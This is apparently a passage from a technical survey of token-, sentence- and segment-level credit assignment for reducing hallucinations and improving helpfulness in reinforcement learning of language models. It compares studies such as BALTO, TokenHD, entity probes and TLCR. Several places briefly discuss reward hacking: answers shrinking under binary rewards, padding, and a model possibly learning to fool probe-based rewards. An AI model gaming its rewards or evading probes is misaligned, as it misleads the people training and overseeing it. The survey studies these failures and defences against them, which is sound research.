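The ablations show that token-level credit can easily be worse than whole-answer credit. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, where proportional GRPO had a Q-Score of 46.9:

| Version of BALTO | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| No positive credit | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
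| Half the positive credit | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Twice the positive credit | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Positive credit fixed at 0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Positive credit fixed at 1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens marked wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

BALTO performed well below proportional GRPO when it penalised a whole claim instead of just the wrong words in it. A claim with a wrong figure also contains the company's name, the year and other words that the model should keep using. The comparison between the two versions of BALTO is the clearest evidence so far that a smaller unit of credit helps, because both have the same verdicts on the same claims.

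Balance mattered just as much, since without any positive credit the model stated fewer facts and still made more errors. Other runs imitated RLFH by giving fixed amounts of credit. In the 100-token example, a fixed credit of 1 would make the total push on supported facts more than thirteen times as large as the push on the error. With fixed credit, the model kept stating facts but learned much less from its mistakes. These runs leave out RLFH's value model and informativeness reward, so they test only fixed credit, not RLFH as a whole.

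The last two rows have the same 20% error rate, but the errors affect different numbers of tokens. In the 100-token example, missing 20% of the wrong tokens affects less than one token. Marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong affects eight, so the model gets a penalty on eleven tokens, only three of which are wrong.

The real checker is far more precise than that. When people reviewed 90 answers, 81.3% of the claims it had flagged as hallucinated really were. Within those claims, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were wrong. So about 77% of penalised tokens deserve the penalty, assuming false alarms cover about as many tokens as true ones. If the checker marks three tokens in the example, fewer than one should be a false alarm, which is under 2% of the supported tokens. The noise test is therefore more than ten times as harsh as the checker's own errors.

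The checker misses wrong tokens more often than it flags correct ones. It found 88.8% of claims, recognised 92.4% of the hallucinated ones and marked 89.8% of the wrong tokens in those, which suggests that about a quarter of wrong tokens escape. BALTO's score of 53.6 already reflects these errors. Since missing another 20% lowered the score by only about five points, a checker for this method should probably leave doubtful cases unflagged.

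### What the theorems cover

Li and colleagues prove two results in favour of token-level credit. The first, mentioned earlier, guarantees a lower variance when the number of wrong tokens is below half the square root of the answer's length $T$. At a constant error rate of 2.77%, the condition becomes

$$0.0277\,T < \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{T}$$

which holds only for answers shorter than about 326 tokens. The formal condition uses the average *square* of the number of wrong tokens, so uneven errors make it stricter. If half the answers had no errors and the rest had twice the average rate, the limit would be about 163 tokens. The variance may well be lower for longer answers too, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

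In training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients had an average size of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the whole-answer methods. The smaller gradients are consistent with less noise, but a gradient that leaves out most tokens will be small anyway. A useful comparison would measure the noise against the part of the gradient that improves the model.

The second theorem concerns the start and end of training. Let $p$ be the probability of a faithful answer. When $p$ is close to zero, GRPO with a binary reward learns slowly, because its expected gradient shrinks with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. But before training, the models here had average values of $p$ between 0.35 and 0.80, where this factor is between 0.40 and its maximum of 0.50. The theorem could still matter for individual questions that the model almost always gets wrong.

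When $p$ is close to one, the penalty for a rare failure is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which Li and colleagues describe as unbounded. In a group of eight, the largest penalty is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, when seven answers are faithful and one fails. The expected gradient also shrinks as failures become rare, as it does in BALTO. BALTO's advantages stay between −1 and 1 only if wrong tokens don't outnumber supported ones. With six wrong tokens and two supported ones, the formula gives each supported token an advantage of +3.

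### Sentence credit with the same judgements

*Copying Is Not Grounding* provides a simpler comparison of ways to assign credit in document-based answers. One of its baselines rewards an answer for the share of its sentences that a checker finds supported, and GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage. Another baseline uses the same verdicts but compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group, so each sentence gets its own advantage. Both use the same KL penalty.

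The table gives averages over five datasets. A model's "own" sentences are those it did not copy from the documents. The models that judged these sentences were not used in training.

| Model | Credit | Own sentences unsupported (%) | Supported own sentences per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | whole answer | 3.92 | 2.03 | 23.3 |
| | sentence | 3.09 | 2.16 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | whole answer | 3.11 | 1.59 | 43.9 |
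| | sentence | 4.50 | 2.42 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | whole answer | 12.47 | 1.10 | 4.0 |
| | sentence | 10.70 | 1.04 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | whole answer | 16.69 | 0.89 | 3.2 |
| | sentence | 14.72 | 0.93 | 2.0 |

Sentence-level credit led to fewer errors than whole-answer credit on three of the four models. On the fourth, whole-answer credit led to fewer errors, but it also made the model refuse 44% of questions, up from about 5% before training. These are single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the overall pattern supports using finer credit for this kind of error.

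Even with sentence-level credit, the trained models copied more than the untrained models on every dataset, because a copied sentence is nearly always supported. BALTO also gives positive credit to a supported fact whether the model copied or paraphrased it, so copying could explain part of its gain.

The study's method, ASC, gives no credit to copied sentences or to empty ones that the question alone supports. Replacing its sentence-level advantage with a whole-answer one on Qwen3.5-9B raised the error rate on four of five datasets, for example from 3.7% to 5.1% on ExpertQA. With the whole-answer advantage, the model also wrote slightly more supported sentences of its own, 3.3 per answer instead of 3.0, so finer credit again improved reliability more than quantity.

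### Binary or proportional?

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the proportional reward had a higher Q-Score than the binary one in five of six settings, including both settings with Llama. But in October 2025, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* had found that the binary reward removed more errors and did less harm to helpfulness.

The newer comparison, by Li and colleagues, isolates the effect of the reward better because it uses the same verdicts for both rewards. In the older one, only the proportional reward penalised unsupported claims. But using the same verdicts also makes the binary reward stricter, since a single unsupported detail fails an answer. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of reward reduced coverage.

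The tasks also differ. When the documents are in front of the model, it can often correct a wrong figure, and a proportional reward gives credit for each correction even if other errors remain. A model that answers from memory may not know the right figure and can only leave it out. A binary reward also gives no signal when all eight answers fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a choice between losing the signal and inviting the model to game the reward. In its example, a search agent's partial-credit score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

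Another possible explanation is the KL penalty, which the older study used and Li and colleagues' objectives lack. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a binary reward has infinitely many optimal policies, including one that always gives the same safe answer, and that a very small KL penalty selects the one closest to the original model. Without the penalty, nothing in the reward favours a detailed faithful answer over a brief one.

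A proportional reward also gives every fully supported answer a score of 1, however short. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Qwen3.5-9B's answers on one dataset shrank from 74 words to 14 when it was trained on such a reward without a KL penalty. With the penalty, they averaged 60 words, though refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. So a missing KL penalty can't by itself explain why the proportional reward did better than the binary one, but it probably hurt the binary reward more, since that reward gives a stronger incentive to shorten answers.

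The choice of metric may explain the most. On faithfulness alone, the two rewards are close, with the proportional one ahead in four of the six Qwen settings and the binary one in two. The large gaps in Q-Score come from informativeness, which counts claims. DeepSeek-v3.2's preferences point the other way:

| Model and dataset | Informativeness, binary | Informativeness, proportional | Wins against BALTO, binary | Wins against BALTO, proportional |
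|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth | 55.6 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinLLM-Eval | 39.1 | 51.1 | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, RAGTruth | 21.3 | 50.9 | 39.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, FinLLM-Eval | 23.3 | 43.6 | 38.8 | 57.7 |

In three of four cases, answers from GRPO with the binary reward did better against BALTO than those from the other GRPO version, despite containing fewer claims. This evidence is indirect because the judge never compared the two GRPO versions with each other. Still, it is consistent with the older study's AlpacaEval results, and padding can also raise the number of claims.

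The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. A binary reward tends to produce fewer claims, and whether that makes the answers worse depends on which claims disappear. Luo and colleagues found that the two kinds of reward performed almost equally well, which is consistent with this reading.

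## Finding the wrong words with detectors and internal probes

BALTO's checker could compare each claim with documents already in the prompt. But many prompts contain no such documents, and reinforcement learning needs fresh labels for new answers at every training step. Researchers have two main ways to make this labeling affordable. They can use strong models to label a sample of answers, then train a smaller detector on those labels. Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token).

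### A detector trained on the marks of four critics

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* introduces TokenHD, a family of detectors for mistakes in reasoning, mainly in mathematics. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem, and four other models, acting as critics, quoted the parts they considered false. Only 64% of these quotations matched the solution exactly, often because a critic had changed the formatting of a formula. Another round of prompting to restore the original wording raised the share to 98%.

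Each critic read a solution several times. If critic $k$ marked token $i$ in a share $a_i^k$ of its readings, the token's label is

$$a_i = \sum_k w_k\, a_i^k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The researchers chose the weights $w_k$ that best reproduced marks from stronger and more expensive models. The critic o4-mini received a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 about 0.30, QwQ-32B about 0.09, and the fourth critic almost nothing. With a cutoff of 0.5, a token that o4-mini always marks counts as wrong even if no other critic marks it, so the other critics matter only where o4-mini is inconsistent. Even so, detectors trained on the combined labels did better than those trained on o4-mini's labels alone.

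The training loss also gives wrong tokens more weight because they are rare. If three of 100 tokens are wrong, each wrong token has a weight of 0.97 and each correct one a weight of 0.03, so both groups have the same total weight.

In the results below, F1 combines the share of marked tokens that are wrong (precision) with the share of wrong tokens that the detector marks (recall). The last column shows how much of a correct solution each model leaves unmarked.

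| Model | F1, Math-500 | F1, olympiad problems | Correct Math-500 solutions, tokens unmarked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 46.0 | 99.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 52.5 | 99.8 |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 70.3 | 99.9 |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 65.0 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 68.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 34.6 | 21.6 | – |

The smallest detector beat a critic more than fifty times its size without needing a written analysis. But an F1 of 65 is still low for a training signal. If precision and recall are equal, about a third of the tokens the detector marks as wrong are actually correct, and it misses about a third of the wrong tokens. BALTO's checker had an F1 of roughly 75 against human reviewers, although it had access to the source documents.

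The last row of the table is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The comparison with TokenHD gives every token the score of its step, which makes some of the gap inevitable. If a 40-token step contains ten wrong tokens, a model that classifies the step correctly still marks the 30 correct tokens as wrong, and its F1 is only 40. Step scores clearly make poor token labels, but a step-level model might detect just as many errors.

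Self-correction is a fairer test of precise error location. GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts to repair its wrong solutions, with hints based on TokenHD's scores that marked either the suspect tokens or the paragraphs around them. If the sample was 236 solutions, which fits all the published percentages, GPT-4o-mini repaired 40 without hints, 45 with paragraph hints, 47 with token hints and 48 with the reference marks. Token hints led to more repairs than paragraph hints on the first attempt (27 against 21), but the final difference was two solutions.

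The researchers also used TokenHD to choose among ten new solutions to each of these problems. The best rule used only the score of the least suspicious token in each solution. It chose a correct solution 35.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the average score over all tokens and 25.8% for a majority vote. If the least suspicious token is that informative, the scores probably reflect the overall quality of the solution as well as the position of the error. A loss that used them as token-level credit would then be less local than it seems.

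The detection scores in the table use the combined error marks of GPT-5 and o3 as the ground truth. Human reviewers, helped by another model, rated these marks 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science. Yet GPT-5 alone scored only 86.7 on Math-500 against marks it had helped produce, so even strong models disagree about where a mistake begins and ends.

TokenHD also transferred unevenly. It worked well on mathematics written by Claude-3.5-Haiku, but its F1 fell to 41.4 on mathematics written by Gemini-2.0-Flash, and to 49.4 and 41.3 on two tests of programs written by GPT-4o-mini. Adding programs to the training data raised the F1 on those two tests to 73.6 and 70.2, but adding Gemini's mathematics raised the F1 on Gemini's mathematics only from 41.4 to 42.5. This is a concern for reinforcement learning, which keeps changing the model whose errors the detector has to find. The researchers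 suggest using TokenHD as a source of token-level rewards but did not train a language model with it.

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, had already built a token-level detector for image descriptions, which was the source of the TLDR baseline in Huang and colleagues' experiments. To avoid the cost of critics, they had Llama-3.1-70B plant errors in correct text, such as wrong counts or swapped positions. Their larger detector classified 98.9% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of tokens were correct, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored above 95%. Its average precision on the wrong tokens, which summarizes performance over all possible cutoffs, was only 45.7 out of 100.

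Fu and colleagues also trained a reward model on the same data with one label per response. Its accuracy on whole responses was 86.7%, against 88.2% for the token-level version, so the finer labels helped only a little there. They were much more useful to people correcting captions. Seeing which words were suspect cut three annotators' average time per caption from 111 seconds to 33.

### Reading errors from the model's own activations

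A separate detector has to process every answer again. A probe can use activations that the language model computes anyway while it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes of the form

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the list of activations at token $i$ in one of the last layers, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. Only $w$ and $b$ are learned. Entities here are mainly names, places, dates and citations. Fact-checking programs that extract claims usually reword them and lose their position in the text, whereas an entity stays where it is.

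Labelling the entities is the expensive step. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. Unsupported and unverifiable entities both counted as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude found 729 of the 904 errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

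The labels also cover too much text. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i \alpha_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the same classification loss as in TOPL, $y$ is 1 for hallucinated text and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The first sum trains the probe on every token. The second uses only the highest score in each entity $s$, so a false entity needs only one high-scoring token, while every token of a true entity must score low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. The probe can thus learn to pick out the most informative token in an entity without a label marking which one it is.

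On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, which means a random hallucinated entity scored higher than a random supported one 87% of the time. Adding LoRA adapters to the probe raised its AUC to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues likewise found that a light probe on one answer performs about as well as compute-heavy methods that need many answers.

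An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues set the cutoff so that the probe flagged 10% of supported entities, it caught 72% of hallucinated ones, though some apparent false alarms may be errors in Claude's labels. If 20 of 100 entities are false, such a probe flags about 14 of them along with eight true ones, so almost two thirds of its flags are right. If training reduces the false entities to five, it flags about four of them along with nine or ten true ones, so most of its flags are wrong. Since false alarms hurt BALTO much more than missed errors did, a probe used for token-level penalties would need a stricter cutoff as the model improved.

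Developers can at least reuse the labels across models. Probes trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC on text by another, and a probe for Mistral-Small-24B performed almost as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models (2025)* used the same kind of entity labels to train both linear probes and small neural networks.

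Entity probes are poorly suited to catching false relations between real entities, and more data may not fix this. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" contains a real person and a real city, and only the relation between them is false. Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, but then the probe's target was no longer a clearly bounded entity.

### Turning probes into rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train a model as well as to monitor it. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, and they trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on prompts from Obeso and colleagues' collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search provided the labels for the probes. Training then proceeds as follows:

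1. Gemma writes a long answer, and one probe finds the span of each checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high enough, a separate prompt asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct the claim and to write a suitable statement.
4. Another probe scores the statement, with separate probes for retractions and corrections. The original Gemma also rates whether the statement is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of the three scores.

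This method judges specific parts of a response, but it applies the reward to the short retraction or correction that follows. The reward does not directly lower the probability of the original false claim, so any improvement in Gemma's first attempt is a side effect of learning to repair its mistakes.

That side effect turned out to be modest. The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, with three components:

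| Source of the reduction | Percentage points | Needs probes while the model is writing? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 | no |
| Inserted corrections make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 | yes |
| Retractions and corrections resolve errors | 13 | yes |

The trained model without the probes would give only the first 10 points. The 58% also depends on best-of-32 sampling, in which Gemma writes 32 possible responses to each suspect claim, a majority vote decides whether to retract or correct the claim, and the reward probe picks the best response of the chosen kind.

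The reduction was 31% when Prasad and colleagues kept the corrections separate instead of inserting them into the answer. The untrained Gemma achieved a similar reduction with the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections, so about half of the main result did not require reinforcement learning.

The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 before training, so the 10-point improvement does not come from saying less. With inserted corrections it made 59.1, a drop of 7%, so greater caution could explain a small part of the 35 points. The monitoring probes caught 56% of the remaining hallucinations. Of those, Gemma corrected 22%, retracted 36% and failed to deal properly with 42%. Retracting a claim makes an answer more honest but doesn't give the reader the missing fact.

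Most scores on general tests barely changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini produced the probe labels and also measured the hallucinations, with much the same prompts and tools. Prasad and colleagues audited its judgements by hand, but any consistent errors could affect both the rewards and the results.

### What the probes save, and whether training breaks them

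Using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,064. The probes cost about $3,818, roughly 90 times less. That figure covers only the calculation of rewards and excludes the Gemini labels used to train the probes, though the cost of those labels matters less the longer training runs. The saving would also be smaller compared with a method such as Binary RAR, which should be much cheaper than a new search for every claim.

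A reward that takes little compute is useless if the model learns to exploit it. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model in training. That model can therefore raise its reward only by writing something different, not by representing the same false statement differently in its own activations.

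The results suggest that this worked. The share of interventions that Gemini judged successful rose over the 360 training steps, even though Gemini's verdicts played no part in the rewards. If the model had mainly learned to fool the probes, that share should have stalled or fallen. Choosing among more candidates also makes a probe's errors matter more, because it favours any statement that the probe overrates. Yet success kept improving up to 256 candidates from the untrained model, where the probes beat Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points.

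After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the new model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. The rates of successful correction and retraction hardly changed, so a deployed system needs only one copy of the model. This comparison used a single training run. It tests whether the probes still rank statements well after training with the frozen copy, but not what would happen if they were run on the changing model's activations throughout training. Prasad and colleagues accept that, even with a frozen copy, further optimisation might eventually lead a model to produce false statements that the probe scores highly.

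### Errors that a program can find

A program can find some errors without a critic or a probe. For example, multilingual models occasionally switch to the wrong language, as when Llama-3.1-8B put Ukrainian words into an answer to a Korean prompt. A program can find the first such word by checking which script its characters belong to. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee et al., 2026) uses this check in a training method that changes the model's predictions only at the point where the error begins.

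At that position, TLPO takes the 16 most probable next tokens, whether or not the model chose them. It extends each by three more tokens, because one character can span several tokens, and checks the script. If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i - \mu)}{\sum_j p_j\,|R_j - \mu|}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_j p_j R_j}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Suppose there are three candidates, a Ukrainian one with probability 0.4 and two Korean ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If the rewards are 0 for Ukrainian and 1 for Korean, then $\mu = 0.5$ and the advantages are −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The negative and positive credit always cancel, as in BALTO. The Korean tokens also receive credit in proportion to their original probabilities, which helps preserve the model's preferences among acceptable words.

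Checking 16 candidates takes almost no effort when the test is a script, but using the same method on a false date would require 16 fact checks at a single position.

Choo and colleagues compared TLPO with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and ORPO, which is related to DPO but needs no reference model. The table gives averages over four models and four languages (Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese). English words count as errors in the strict version but not in the lenient one.

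| Training | Clean answers, lenient (%) | General accuracy, lenient | Clean answers, strict (%) | General accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

In the lenient version, supervised fine-tuning removed as many errors as TLPO but lowered general accuracy by almost eight points, while TLPO lowered it by 0.3. The case for local losses predicts this pattern. However, TLPO learns from errors in the model's own answers, while fine-tuning imitates stored answers, so the source of the text may explain much of the difference.

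GRPO would have been a better comparison, since it also trains on the model's own answers. Choo and colleagues tried it with a reward of +1 for a clean answer and −1 for any other, but left out the results because the answers kept getting shorter. This looks like the reward hacking that Long and colleagues saw in image descriptions.

The strict version shows that accurate labels can still be unhelpful. A program can recognise English words almost perfectly, but many of them are abbreviations or technical terms that belong in the answer, and penalising them lowered TLPO's general accuracy by two points. Choo and colleagues expect the method to be harder to extend to general correctness or helpfulness, because a fault of that kind is often spread through the answer and a program can't locate it at a single position.

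## Dividing helpfulness among the words of an answer

Under the hypothesis behind local losses, helpfulness is a quality of the whole answer. But several groups have split a preference between whole answers into separate rewards for phrases or tokens, and most report that this made their models more helpful.

The preference usually enters training through a reward model. Given a preferred answer $y^w$ and a rejected answer $y^l$, this model learns to score the first one higher by minimising

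$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^w) - R(x,y^l)\big)$$

This loss uses only the score at the last token of each answer, and holistic PPO likewise gives each new answer a single score at its end.

### Attention weights as shares of the reward

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from early 2024, takes advantage of something the reward model computes anyway. Its attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the calculation at the last token, where the score comes out. The researchers average the weights in the final layer, rescale them to add up to one, and use them to divide the score:

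$$r_t = \alpha_t\, R(x,y), \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Italy and the model answers "It is Rome, the City of Love", which is a nickname for Paris. To use invented numbers, if the answer's score is 1.0 and the attention weights are 0.1 for "It is", 0.5 for "Rome" and 0.4 for the nickname, the rewards equal the weights, so the wrong nickname gets nearly as much reward as "Rome". Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score for the whole answer. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

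The value model partly corrects for this. With an expected total of 2.0, it would predict 0.8 for the last 40% of the reward. The nickname receives only 0.4, so its advantage is −0.4 (for $\lambda = 1$). This understates the damage, because the nickname lowered the total by 1.0 but the other 60% of the reward has already gone to earlier words. The guarantee from potential-based shaping also holds only loosely here, since each token's share depends on how the answer ends as well as on the text so far.

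The researchers compared attention weights with ordinary RLHF and with an even split, which gives every token the same share. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task and model | Whole answer | Even split | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

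In dialogue, the task closest to general helpfulness, the even split achieved about 86% of the gain from attention weights, although it contains no information about which words matter. So most of the benefit there seems to come from giving PPO some reward earlier in the answer. In the film reviews, ordinary RLHF became unstable when the researchers forced the model to write longer texts, while the even split and the attention weights stayed stable. The researchers did not search widely for settings that might have stabilised ordinary RLHF.

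On AlpacaEval 2.0, the dialogue model trained with attention weights beat the one trained with ordinary RLHF in 69.3% of the judging model's comparisons. These comparisons predate AlpacaEval's correction for length, so longer answers could explain part of the margin.

### Learning token scores from edits

*TLCR* (2024) gets its token labels from edits. Given a preferred and a rejected answer, GPT-4 improves the rejected one with as few changes as possible. Words it removes or replaces are labeled negative, words it adds are labeled positive, and the rest are neutral. A copy of Llama-2-7B learns to predict these labels. If it gives a token the probability $D$ of being positive, the token's reward is $2D - 1$, which ranges from −1 to 1.

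The policy was another Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 scored its answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations.

| Training | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.90 |
| Whole-answer PPO, human preferences | 4.68 |
| Whole-answer PPO, GPT-4's edits | 4.21 |
| Token rewards of −1, 0 or 1 | 4.89 |
| TLCR | 5.04 |

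On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 also preferred TLCR to whole-answer PPO 77.2% of the time, in a version of the test that doesn't correct for length. The reward model in the third row learned from the same rejected answers and edits as TLCR, so GPT-4's rewritten text alone does not explain the gain. But the two methods still differ in both their judgements and how they assign credit within an answer. Adding up TLCR's token rewards and giving the total at the last token would have separated the effects of these two differences.

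GPT-4 also both edited the answers and judged the results, so TLCR may have partly trained the policy to match GPT-4's preferences. Whole-answer PPO scored slightly higher than TLCR (4.28 against 4.13) on the reward model trained from human preferences, but that measure is biased too, since whole-answer PPO trained directly on it. Five human annotators compared the outputs of four methods on 100 prompts and picked TLCR's 45% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

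The published examples suggest that these token scores detect local faults that make an answer less helpful. One answer names Elon Musk as the head of the confectionery company Mars, and the name gets a negative score. A misspelling of "samosa" and the repeated sentences in a list of prime numbers also get negative scores. An unhelpful answer can therefore be a good target for local penalties when an error in a few words makes it unhelpful.

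Because the rewards add up over tokens, the balance between positive and negative rewards also affects answer length. When the researchers removed the negative rewards, the model wrote longer answers because these earned more positive reward. When they removed the positive rewards, it wrote shorter answers.

### Rewards for short segments

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* that a token is too small a unit to judge, because it is often only a fragment of a word. They start a new segment wherever the next token is hard to predict, which tends to produce short phrases. Their reward model scores each segment, and training adjusts the scores so that the average is higher for preferred answers than for rejected ones. This requires preference labels only for whole answers. During PPO, they divide each segment's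 reward evenly among its tokens.

They compared four sizes of unit on Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8B parameters. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.9 | 14.4 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Whole answer | 27.1 | 29.1 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
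| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.9 | 2,626 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.5 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.8 | 26.5 | 1,940 | 27.2 | 7.58 |
| Segment scores, given once at the end | 27.2 | 28.2 | 2,079 | 30.9 | 7.38 |

Segment rewards did best on all three tests, with answers only 4% longer than those from whole-answer training. Length matters because adjusting for it can change the ranking, as it did for sentence rewards, which beat whole-answer rewards on AlpacaEval's raw win rate but lost after the adjustment.

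The last row comes close to isolating credit. It uses the segment reward model but gives the policy only the average score, at the end of the answer. The results then fall back to about the level of ordinary whole-answer training. So the better results came from assigning the rewards to segments, and the segment reward model was no better than the ordinary one at judging complete answers. (The totals do differ somewhat, because segment-level training adds up normalised rewards instead of averaging them.)

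Segments also scored highest on two other models. For Phi3.1-mini, the length-controlled scores were 19.4 for whole answers (1,542 characters per answer), 22.5 for tokens (1,687) and 26.2 for segments (1,795). For Llama-3-8B, they were 21.2 for whole answers (2,218), 23.8 for tokens (1,744) and 25.1 for segments (2,264).

The gain depends heavily on how PPO scales the rewards. Segments near the start of an answer tend to score differently from those near the end, so Yin and colleagues normalise each reward by its position. With three simpler schemes, the length-controlled score on Phi3-mini was between 17.3 and 20.3, far below whole-answer training. Putting each segment's reward on a single token instead of dividing it gave the best Arena-Hard score, 39.1, but a lower length-controlled score of 26.0 and answers of 2,666 characters. A researcher who tried segment rewards without these adjustments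 could easily have concluded that helpfulness can't be divided.

In another run, Yin and colleagues used an ordinary whole-answer reward model to score the segments. The length-controlled score fell to 14.4, lower than before training, and answers shrank to 691 characters. An ordinary reward model is trained to score only finished answers, and its outputs at earlier tokens are close to noise.

### What a score on an unfinished answer should mean

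Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes a definition for those earlier outputs. The score after token $t$ should be the final reward one would expect, given the answer so far:

$$R(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

Nikulkov adds two terms to the usual preference loss to train a reward model with this property. One penalises the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and the other penalises the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores. Both terms treat the later score as fixed, so the early estimates move towards the final score and not the reverse. PPO's value model learns from the same kinds of target, which explains the title.

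Each token's reward can then be the change in score it causes. The table shows these rewards for the answer about Rome, again with invented numbers.

| Words | Share by attention | Expected final score after these words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Rome | +0.5 | 2.0 | +2.2 |
| , the City of Love | +0.4 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

Both methods divide the same total, but only the second penalises the false nickname. Nikulkov's 32B model behaved like the second method on similar answers. Its score dipped after "It is", rose sharply at "Rome", and fell when the answer called Rome the City of Love. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of an 8, a model's score dropped at the 10 and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct.

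To test the scores more broadly, Nikulkov cut both answers in each pair in half and checked how often the reward model still favoured the one that people or other models had preferred when comparing the full answers.

| Reward model | Half answers, ordinary training | Half answers, new training | Full answers, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.4% |
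| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.6% |

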